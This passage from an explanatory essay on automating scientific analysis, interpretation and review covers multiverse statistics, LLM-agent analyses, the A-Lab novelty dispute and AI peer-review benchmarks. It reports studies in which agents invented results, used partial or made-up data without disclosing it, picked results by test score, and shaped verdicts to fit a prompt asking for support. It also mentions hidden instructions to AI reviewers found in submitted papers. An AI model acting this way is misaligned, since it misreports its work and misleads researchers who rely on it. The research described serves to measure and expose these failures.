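Analyses of the same data are not independent. Dropping the edge wells leaves most of the readings unchanged, so the analyses with and without them will often be wrong together. If all the analyses always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5 per cent however many the researcher ran. In practice it usually lies between 5 per cent and the figure for independent tests. A researcher who tests after each of five equal batches, including all the data so far each time, has about a 14 per cent chance of at least one false positive, compared with 23 per cent for five independent tests. There is no simple formula for the 256 yeast analyses, but the researcher can simulate experiments with no real effect and count how many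 give at least one false positive.

The researcher does not need to run all 256 analyses to have this problem. Choosing a single analysis that seems sensible after looking at the data can have the same effect, because different data would have made a different analysis seem sensible. Software that always analyses data the same way avoids this problem if somebody chose the method before seeing the data. The method may still be wrong for the experiment, in which case the software will repeat the error every time.

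### Many analysts, human and machine

Researchers have measured how much these choices matter by giving many people the same data. In a 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams tested whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and 8 of 72 teams found support for the hypothesis. Such studies are rare because they take months or years to coordinate.

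The same exercise takes little effort with language models. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models at four levels of output randomness. The output differed even between runs with identical settings, and agents could reach different conclusions from the same data. The models had only one attempt at writing the code and could not see errors and revise, so the results may not hold for agents that can.

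Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, used AI agents in about 5,000 runs. Each agent received a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and made the other choices itself. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely. A separate AI auditor read the full record of every run and rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Even among the runs that passed, the estimates for the television question ranged from negative to positive.

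Bertran and colleagues also changed how the prompt described the hypothesis. Calling it plausible or implausible had a modest effect on how often runs supported it, while asking for evidence in its favour had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points in one dataset and 66 in another between agents told it was implausible and agents openly encouraged to search for a supporting analysis. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs instructed to seek confirmation, compared with less than a quarter of the others. The rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The models were two versions of Claude 4.5 and two of Qwen3, all from 2025.

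Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT 5.5 in Codex, on the immigration data from the human study. They ran each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. The table shows how many runs ended with the conclusion that the data supported the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States that the analyst believes the hypothesis and wants tougher immigration laws | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
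| Asks for the defensible results that fit the hypothesis best | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief changed some of the methods but not the average estimates, and differences of one or three runs could easily be due to chance. Among the human teams, those opposed to immigration had reported slightly more negative effects than neutral teams, though the two groups declared support equally often. Under the third prompt, Claude Code's verdicts changed dramatically while its estimates hardly changed.

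Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the third prompt, only eight did. But 18 runs with the third prompt ended in support and only 12 had no rule, so missing rules can't explain at least six of those results. The agents' failure to apply the rules they had stated may matter more, since the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two.

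In both experiments, mentioning the user's opinion had a small effect, and directly asking for support could have a large one. But Codex hardly responded to the request, so susceptibility depends on the model. In these cases a person had made the decisive choice by writing the prompt, and Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their prompts along with their code and data.

### Choices that never reach the paper

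Agents that run whole projects also choose what to test their methods on and which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such agents, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, working out whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule, so that the agents could not have seen the answers in training.

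In machine learning, researchers normally fit a method on training data, compare versions of it on validation data, and use a separate test set once at the end. Luo and colleagues looked for four ways of getting this wrong:

- choosing benchmarks, the datasets on which methods compete, because they are easy
- letting test data leak into training
- reporting whichever measure of success looks best
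- trying many versions and reporting the one with the best test score

Both systems chose benchmarks poorly. When Agent Laboratory was given a list of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four in 82 per cent of the runs in which it chose any. The AI Scientist picked from the easiest group 18 per cent of the time, and 47 per cent of the time when the prompt included the best previous scores.

Neither system trained on the test data. But in five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist used only part of the data it received or made up its own, and it did not always mention this in its papers. Luo and colleagues had deliberately mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test examples, so a sound method should have scored about 80 or 70 per cent at most. The AI Scientist reported scores between 97 and 100 per cent in four of these five runs.

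Agent Laboratory's choice of measures depended on their order in the prompt. When one of two equally good measures came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, but when the other came first, it usually reported both. There was no sign that the systems chose measures to make their results look better.

The clearest failure was that the systems chose results by their test scores. Luo and colleagues took five completed experiments and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist never selected this experiment before the swap, but selected it in 49 per cent of 200 trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's selection rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

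Readers of the finished papers would struggle to spot any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model, a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether projects contained a given flaw. Half of them did, some because the researchers had inserted it. The model was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the projects without the flaw.

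The systems and the auditor behind these figures date from 2025. Newer agents may make fewer such mistakes, and a newer auditor would probably detect more from the logs. The paper alone would still be a weak basis for an audit, because even an excellent reader can't reliably detect a change of dataset that the paper doesn't mention.

### The case for automating the analysis

The first argument for automation is consistency. A tired researcher may drop an odd reading one day and keep a similar one another day, whereas a program applies the same rule to every reading. Several of Douglas's interviewees gave reproducibility as a reason to automate laboratory work. Language models are less consistent than ordinary programs, since the same prompt can lead to different analyses. But a researcher can have an agent write the analysis program once, check it, and run it unchanged on all the data.

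Automation can also leave better records. People seldom write down every model they tried and abandoned, while software can log every command. Alizadeh and colleagues showed how much detailed records help when they asked their agents to reproduce the coefficients in the published immigration study. With only a description of the methods, the agents almost never matched the exact figures, although they got the direction and significance right in about 70 to 80 per cent of cases. With the original code, both agents matched all the coefficients. The code specified four choices about the sample that were missing from the paper and its supplement.

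Such records help outsiders only if researchers publish them. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that developers had released code for 83 per cent of them. Developers had released either execution logs or random seeds (the numbers needed to repeat a run's random steps) for only 38 per cent.

The strongest argument is that a machine can run every reasonable analysis and publish them all. If the yeast researcher reports all 256 results, nobody can accuse the laboratory of picking the best one, and readers can see which choices matter. If the effect disappears whenever the analysis drops the wells with no growth, they know to find out why nothing grew there. Archambault and colleagues add that a machine can try methods the researcher has never heard of. Bertran and colleagues would like any AI-generated analysis to include this kind of reporting. They also tested an older result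 this way, by giving agents one human team's documented method from the referee study and letting them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, so the team's undocumented choices made little difference.

Agents are not independent analysts, so their analyses should not be counted as votes. If 90 per cent of an agent's analyses agree, this may partly reflect the agent's habits. In the immigration study, at most three of the 20 human teams' models were identical. For the two agents, the largest groups of identical models had 17 and 18 members, mostly because the agents repeated their checks on a favourite model. Half of Claude Code's runs used the same 13 countries as the earlier published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams.

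Somebody also has to decide which analyses are reasonable. Bertran and colleagues concede that there are too many for people to review comprehensively, and that an AI auditor's verdict depends on the standards it applies. They sorted the agents' choices into a fixed list of categories, but *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a paper on mapping such choices, notes that about a third of the 1,120 items Bertran's group recovered did not fit. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the options in advance, as another group did with seven kinds of choice, but then the researchers decide what the agents may vary. In the yeast experiment, half of the 256 analyses drop the wells with no growth. If the missing gene killed those cells, all 128 of these analyses are wrong, and a biologist would have to recognize this before anyone could draw a conclusion from the count.

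## Automated interpretation: from a result to a claim

Suppose the biologist works out why the wells were empty, and every remaining analysis shows that the altered yeast grows more slowly. The biologist still doesn't know what the deleted gene does. Interpretation is the step from an analysed result to a claim about the world. It is separate from analysis because the same correct result can support several claims. Adam's conclusion about glutaminase probably went wrong at this step, because the growth data fitted two explanations.

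### Why the data may not settle the claim

Xu and colleagues distinguish three ways an automated laboratory can fail. It can run a different experiment from the one intended, choose uninformative experiments, or make a claim that its records don't support. A change in a signal may come from the sample, from drift in the apparatus or from the measurement itself, so a laboratory can run well-chosen experiments correctly and still misread the results. Xu and colleagues add that a system tuned to a single overall score can run more experiments without supporting its claims any better.

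Probability theory shows when knowledge from outside the data has to decide. For two rival claims, A and B,

odds of A against B after the result = odds before × P(result if A) / P(result if B)

If the result is equally likely under both claims, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A chemist may know from the ingredients and the furnace temperature that a familiar compound is nine times as likely as a new one. If both compounds would give the same measurement, the familiar one is still nine times as likely after it. The chemist can tell the two apart only with other knowledge or a different kind of measurement. A program can do this calculation too, but only if somebody has included the familiar compound among the possibilities.

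### How the A-Lab identified its products

The best-known dispute over automated interpretation concerns the A-Lab in Berkeley. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Nature later corrected the paper and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in its title.

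The researchers took their targets from the Materials Project, a database of known and computed crystal structures. They looked for compounds that calculations predicted to be stable and that were missing from the main database of experimentally determined structures. For each target, software proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product.

The laboratory then identified the product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each crystal structure gives a pattern of peaks. A mixture gives the patterns of all its components on top of one another.

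A neural network compared each measured pattern with reference patterns for the target and for known compounds made of the same elements. The A-Lab had no measured pattern for any target, so the researchers simulated one for each from its computed structure. They trained the network on 200 artificial variants of each reference pattern, to imitate strain, impurities and other imperfections. The software ran the network 100 times, with a random half of its connections switched off each time. It took the most frequent answer as its prediction, and used the share of runs that gave that answer as its confidence.

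A second program checked the prediction by Rietveld refinement, a standard method that adjusts a model of the sample until its calculated pattern is as close as possible to the measured one. The program could change the dimensions of the crystal, the size of the particles and the amount of each compound. A common measure of the remaining misfit is

R_wp = √( Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² )

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle, and w is a weight that reflects the precision of the measurement. A low value means that the patterns agree. It doesn't show that the model is chemically sensible, or that no other model would fit as well.

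### What the critics found

Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media soon after the paper appeared. According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then proposed that they work together on a fuller analysis. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) published the resulting analysis as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They examined 43 products, the original 41 and two more that the Berkeley researchers had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, and concluded that none was a new material.

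In seven of these products, the target made up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues counted errors in the other 36 and found that 35 of them had at least one.

| Problem | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the refinement differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 |
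| The identification is right, but the compound had already been reported | 3 |

The most common problem is that the computed structures leave out disorder. They give each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real materials two similar metals often share one set of positions at random. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this kind, so an ordered version of a known disordered material could look like a new compound.

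One example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide of magnesium and nickel. In the predicted compound, the two metals occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern lacks this peak and matches a simpler structure, the same as table salt's, with magnesium and nickel sharing positions.

The spacing of the atoms even gives the composition. In a random mixture, the length of the crystal's repeating unit changes roughly in proportion to the share of each metal. It is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) in pure magnesium oxide, 4.172 in nickel oxide and 4.203 in the sample. The share of nickel is therefore about

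(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

or close to one nickel atom for every three of magnesium, as the formula requires. The sample had the right composition, but it was a mixture of two oxides that chemists had studied for years.

Diffraction could not show whether a compound of lead, antimony and tin was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so the two versions have nearly identical patterns. Chemists had described the disordered version in the 1980s, and Leeman and colleagues could explain the measured pattern with this known compound and some tin oxide.

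The critics had to reconstruct the data from published images, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. These limitations matter more where the critics propose a different mixture of compounds than where a predicted peak is missing.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's two leaders, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, the reply included new evidence that the products contained the right elements. That evidence would help rebut the charge that the laboratory had made something else entirely, but it can't show whether the atoms were ordered. Ceder also wrote, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement". Ceder said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve, not what a person could do with its data.

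Nature published the correction in January 2026 (Dairaghi, 2026, *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*). The researchers had refined the diffraction patterns again by hand, and outside reviewers had assessed the new analysis. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They upheld 36 of the remaining 40 reported successes and called four inconclusive, because diffraction alone could not distinguish those targets from other known compounds. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63 per cent.

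The correction also says that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". This is hard to reconcile with the original text, which said that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports, to the researchers' knowledge. The corrected paper acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

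Later accounts sometimes report only part of this outcome. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) write that none of the compounds were truly novel. They mention the correction, but not the 36 successes it upheld.

The 36 successes in the correction and the 36 products in which the critics counted errors are different sets. For example, the critics' set includes Mg₃NiO₄, which the Berkeley researchers count separately because they finished it by hand. The two groups also asked different questions. Szymanski and colleagues asked whether the target was in the sample, and accepted a disordered version if it had the same composition and crystal structure. Leeman and colleagues asked whether the sample contained anything new. By these criteria, the Mg₃NiO₄ sample contained the target but nothing new.

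The two groups disagree more directly about some of the poor fits. Leeman and colleagues think known compounds explain several of these patterns better, whereas the Berkeley researchers say that a satisfactory fit requires the target compound in all 36 of their successes.

### Where a crystallographer would have stepped in

The most important stage came after the software had found a fit and before anyone called the product a new compound. At that point, a crystallographer would have asked what else could give the same pattern. Leeman and colleagues recommend testing the pattern against leftover ingredients, contaminants and known compounds that could form from the same ingredients. A researcher should claim a new material only if these can't explain the evidence.

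For Mg₃NiO₄, this would have meant looking for the peak at 21 degrees. For the tin compound, it would have meant recognizing that diffraction was not enough to identify it, and either finding another test or making a weaker claim. In a third case, the A-Lab reported a new oxide of potassium and manganese after heating the ingredients to 1,000 °C. A known oxide of these metals forms when potassium permanganate breaks down above 800 °C, and Leeman and colleagues consider it a likely product here too.

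Researchers could also have caught errors when choosing targets, by searching for known disordered versions. Before publishing, they could have purified the products and measured their composition by another method, as chemists normally do for a new material.

A self-driving laboratory acts on its own interpretations. The A-Lab, for example, stops looking for a better recipe once its software reports that the target makes up more than half of the product, so a misreading can end the search too soon.

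*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that laboratory judgement relies partly on unwritten knowledge, such as a feeling that a curve has the wrong shape. The A-Lab's errors are only weak evidence for this, since many of the known compounds were in published databases. The system mostly lacked an instruction to take those compounds seriously as alternatives, and programmers can add one.

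*Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025), from the Berkeley group, describes a program that searches through combinations of known compounds, refines the promising ones and reports all those that fit about equally well. An expert or a further measurement is then needed to choose between them. In one test, the main product's pattern was close to those of two known oxides of chromium and manganese. The product's atomic spacing lay between theirs, which suggested an intermediate composition, and this matched the proportions of the ingredients.

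Fei and colleagues also tested *Dara* on 20 mixtures of known composition. It identified every component in 18 of them from a two-minute scan and in all 20 from an eight-minute scan, compared with 16 and 18 for Jade, a widely used commercial program. On 20 reaction products made in the A-Lab, *Dara*'s first answer accounted for every peak in 15 patterns. A human expert's answers did so in 16 and Jade's in seven. But the expert had seen *Dara*'s suggestions, and an answer that accounts for every peak can still be wrong.

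Later programs go further in matching patterns. *MatDiffract*, a platform presented in July 2026, combines a fast search with automated refinement, and its developers tested it on 875 experimental patterns of single compounds. Peaks that the expected compounds don't explain are harder. *Automated multiphase identification and refinement in powder diffraction using mismatch-tolerant machine learning* (2026) calls them a persistent bottleneck because a person usually has to step in, and presents a program meant to handle them.

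### How language-model agents treat evidence

The A-Lab's software could interpret only diffraction patterns. Language-model agents can interpret many kinds of evidence and explain their reasoning in words, so researchers can examine how they get from a result to a claim. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined this in more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific domains. The runs used GPT-4o from August 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Each model ran in two scaffolds, which are programs that prompt the model and pass it the results from its tools.

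Some tasks mainly required the agent to carry out a procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required it to form and test hypotheses. In one of the latter, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, testing flame colours and watching for solids to form. A single reaction may fit several ions, and the agent had only a limited amount of solution for further tests. The best agent scored below 60 per cent on the hardest version.

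For a sample of runs, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to a conclusion. It also marked the links between steps, such as which hypothesis a test addressed. The researchers then counted several patterns.

| What happened during the run | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent stated a hypothesis without designing a test for it | 53% |
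| The agent obtained a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| The agent used several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

In tasks that required hypotheses, the share of runs with an untested claim rose to 63 per cent. The agents did not adapt their reasoning much to the kind of problem. This matters most when several explanations are possible, as in the A-Lab case.

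Some of the figures overstate the problem. An agent whose first idea was right may have had no reason to update it, but its run still counts towards the 71 per cent. Agents ignored results most often in the procedural tasks, in 82 per cent of runs, but they also performed best there, so some of those results probably didn't matter. The labels seem fairly reliable, since on 25 runs the model agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

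The agents' low reliability is harder to explain away. In identifying ions and in working out molecular structures from spectra, an agent's chance of succeeding on every attempt fell below 5 per cent within four to six attempts. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt would do about as badly over five attempts, since 0.5^5 ≈ 0.03.

The researchers also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps helped in procedural tasks such as building a machine-learning model. In tasks that required hypotheses, agents improved only when given nearly the whole run.

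Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way such agents reach their results can't justify the resulting claims. Later tests can still justify a claim, however the agent reached it. For example, when King's group purified three proteins by hand, the tests supported the conclusions Adam's software had reached. But if nobody runs such tests, readers have to judge the claim mostly by the agent's reasoning.

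These results apply to models that were no longer the newest by late 2026. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a measured limitation is evidence about one model on one date. This seems especially relevant here, because Ríos-García and colleagues found that differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the variation in success that their statistical model explained, and the scaffold for only 1.5 per cent. A newer model might therefore do much better on the same tasks.

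Other evidence on newer models is mixed. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code, running a 2026 model, failed at interpretation: its verdicts changed although its estimates hardly moved. Gusev and Bernal Neira had better results with their agents' theoretical work, but much of that work could be checked by proof or computation, unlike the interpretation of an ambiguous diffraction pattern.

### Human interpreters also overclaim

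The A-Lab's mistakes were partly human. The software only identified targets that the researchers had chosen. The researchers wrote the paper and called the materials novel, and Nature's reviewers accepted it. When the automated refinement fitted badly and the researchers suspected disorder, they substituted disordered structures by hand and still counted the products as successes.

Human skill at refinement also varies widely. Kleeberg (2024), writing on a mailing list while the A-Lab was in the news, quoted a report on a sample-analysis competition. Participants with the same software sometimes produced "extraordinarily bad results" when they used it wrongly, and a disproportionate share of the worst performers had used the Rietveld method. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the A-Lab's refinement was at the level of a complete novice, which implies that human novices make such mistakes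 too.

The confusion over disorder has continued in more recent work. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, says prediction tools often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered compounds. In one of Juelsholt's examples, MatterGen, a Microsoft system for proposing materials, predicted a supposedly new compound, TaCr₂O₆, but the material researchers then made was disordered.

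Experts can also reject a correct claim. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which was impossible for a crystal under the accepted rules. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years. But the material was a quasicrystal, whose atoms are ordered but don't repeat at regular intervals, and Shechtman later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Bisht and colleagues think a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have dismissed the pattern too.

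They also gave 12 leading models from four providers tasks in interpretation and hypothesis generation, and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. A laboratory that asks several models to interpret a result may therefore not get independent opinions. Human experts who learned from the same textbook can have the same problem, as Shechtman's critics did.

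## Automated quality control

Quality control means the checks used to decide whether data, code, proofs or papers are good enough to rely on. It should prevent people from accepting unsound claims, as Nature's reviewers did with the A-Lab's claim of novelty, and from rejecting correct ones, as Shechtman's critics did. Machines do a growing share of this checking, and how far people can rely on the results depends on what the machines checked.

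### Reading, running and proving

A reviewer can read a paper, run its code or check its proofs. Suppose a paper reports that yeast without a certain gene grows 20 per cent more slowly. A reader may notice that the abstract gives 20 per cent and a table gives 12, or that the researchers never compared the two strains on the same plate. Running the code on the original readings shows whether they give 20 per cent. Proof checking applies only to mathematics, such as a theorem about how quickly a search algorithm finds the right gene.

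| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Whether the paper agrees with itself and with what the reader knows | Whether the researchers did what the paper describes |
| Running the code | Whether the data and code give the reported numbers | Whether the data are sound, and whether the numbers support the claim |
| Checking a proof | Whether a formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the formal statement means what its author intended |

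None of these checks can replace repeating an experiment. If a robot swapped two plates, the paper may still be consistent and the code may still reproduce every number in it.

### How many errors reviewers find

Human referees mostly read the manuscript, and they miss many of its problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in controlled trials in medicine, referees found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and that training helped little. Referees of the same manuscript also agree only weakly.

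Several benchmarks apply the same method to language models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as contradictions between sections. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by deleting important sentences. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subject areas.

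| Benchmark | Best single system | Several systems pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 71% | Not reported |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 81% | Not reported |
| Litvak, psychology | 71% | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight areas | 72% | 83% |

These figures are much higher than the human ones, but the errors were different, so the figures don't show that AI reviewers are two or three times as good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, in which 45 scientists assessed AI and human reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. They judged GPT-5.2's reviews at least as good as those of the top-rated human reviewer for 48.6 per cent of papers, and at least as good as those of the lowest-rated one for 73.4 per cent. The AI reviewers could consult the paper's code and outside literature. The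 scientists rated the quality of the reviews rather than counting the errors the reviewers caught.

In Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark, the share of errors found depended heavily on both the model and its instructions. With a one-sentence prompt for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found about 60 per cent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent. A prompt of nearly 6,000 words on what to check and how raised Claude to 53 per cent and Gemini to 37 per cent but hardly changed GPT-5.5's result.

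Across the capable systems, reviewers found the mildest general errors, such as typos, more often than errors one grade more serious, such as results that didn't match the methods. The detection rate fell from 54 to 41 per cent in astrophysics and from 71 to 45 per cent in machine learning. Each figure rests on only 15 planted errors, but the drop appears in both fields. A reviewer can spot a typo by reading one sentence, but has to compare distant parts of the paper to find a mismatch between methods and results.

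Omissions can be even harder to detect, because a reviewer has to know that a sentence should be there to notice that it is missing. Every system in Litvak's benchmark missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the assurance that the researchers had reported every measure. No system flagged that there might be unreported measures.

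A reviewer that objects to everything would find every error, so false alarms matter too. Litvak did not measure them. Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review the unaltered papers, and for most systems less than 10 per cent of the objections were clearly false. But of the objections to the mathematics, 30 per cent were false in astrophysics and 67 per cent in machine learning. Language models did much of the scoring, with calculations to check some objections. A person checked the scoring of detected errors for one paper.

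All these benchmarks used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so newer models may find more errors. The planted errors may also differ from the ones researchers make. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is, and a system could score well by finding types that rarely occur.

### The AI reviewers at Agents4Science

A journal or conference needs referees to give a verdict as well as find errors. At Agents4Science, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every complete submission from 1 to 6. Bianchi and colleagues had adjusted the models' shared instructions until their scores for earlier papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tracked the human scores.

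The three models still used the scale very differently. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. On the 79 papers that a human expert also read, GPT-5 differed from the human score by 0.91 points on average, Claude by 1.09 and Gemini by 2.73, which is more than half the range of the scale. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected its positive results were cherry-picked.

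A uniformly generous reviewer doesn't change the ranking of papers, but it lets more of them pass a fixed threshold. Papers needed an average score of 4.0 to reach the human experts. A paper that the other two models each scored 3 would still pass if Gemini gave it a 6. The human experts did not read the papers below the threshold, so the comparison can't show how many good papers the models rejected.

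The conference also used simpler automated checks. One searched the web for every reference and found at least one suspicious one in 142 of the 253 submissions. Another looked for hidden instructions to the AI reviewers and found them in two papers, which the organizers did not accept. The researcher Nick Brown had also found such instructions hidden in the figures of published papers, according to a Retraction Watch report relayed in *No. 036* of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026).

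### Why nine judges can be worth two votes

One remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to ask several and take the majority view or the average. This works well if their errors are independent, because when one reviewer is wrong, another is likely to be right, but extra reviewers add nothing if they all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that each of n judges makes errors of the same typical size, and that any two judges' errors have a correlation of r. The variance of the judges' average error, which measures how widely it scatters, is

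variance of the average = (variance for one judge / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of k independent judges would have a variance of one judge's variance divided by k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent votes that the panel is worth:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8r) independent votes, which is nine votes when r = 0, two when r ≈ 0.44, and one when r = 1.

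*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. On another task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

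Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because as n grows, k approaches 1/r, or about 2.6 votes for a correlation of 0.39. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent correlated votes either, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Unanimous agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks. All nine models agreed on 319 sentence pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. Kohli estimates that this figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if the models' errors had been independent. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent.

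Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions are worth between four and six independent votes. The comparison with models favours people, because the human majority also defined the right answers. If the models systematically read a sentence differently from most people, that difference counts as a shared error. Judging pairs of sentences is also very different from reviewing a paper.

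The three reviewers' scores at Agents4Science had an average correlation of 0.48, but this figure can't be used as r in the formula, because r is the correlation between reviewers' errors. Three perfect reviewers would give identical scores, with a correlation of 1 and no errors. The 0.48 figure combines justified agreement about which papers are good with mistakes that the models share, and nobody can separate the two without knowing how good the papers really are.

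The formula also applies to averaging and voting, not to collecting faults. One reviewer is enough to spot an error, so pooling helps whenever reviewers find different ones. In Litvak's benchmark, pooling raised the total from 71 to 93. Zubeldia and colleagues' own reviewer, Skepthical, found 80 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics, and Claude Code found 91 per cent. Their detections were almost unrelated, so one would expect both to miss only about

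0.20 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02

or 2 per cent of these errors. The price is a longer list of objections. The eleven runs in Litvak's results table produced 3,641 comments on ten papers. Some of these comments repeat each other, others may point to real faults that were there before, and an unknown number are wrong. Someone has to sort them, and for many of them the quickest way is to run something.

### What running the code adds

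A paper's code can differ from what the paper describes, even when the paper reads well. Torres gives an example from Carlisle Rainey of Florida State University in which the authors intended a normal distribution with a variance of 2. The statistics program Stan takes a standard deviation instead, so the variance became 4. A referee who sees only the paper cannot find this mistake.

Human referees rarely have time to check whether a paper's results can be reproduced, and authors often don't make it possible. In a 2018 study, researchers asked for the data and code behind 204 randomly chosen papers in the journal Science, and could reproduce the results of only 26 per cent. Agents have made this kind of check much easier. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an agent that tried to reproduce selected calculations from 111 published papers in computational physics and raised substantive concerns about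 roughly two fifths of them.

An agent that can run code doesn't necessarily do so. Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a PDF, a set of mathematical tools and a one-sentence prompt. It wrote no scripts and found 42 per cent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. With a long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts over the whole set of papers and found 91 per cent. The same model found 79 per cent with the long prompt but no tools, so the longer instructions account for much of the gain.

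Claude Code could also download the papers that a manuscript cited, but it never did, even with the long prompt. Skepthical, which has to retrieve them, found 47 per cent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27 per cent. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models had already learned about the cited papers in training.

### A Society of AI Scientists

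The largest test of these checks so far is *A Society of AI Scientists* (November 2026), led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. Maier (2026) describes it in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories did research, posted it to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code, fix errors or edit papers.

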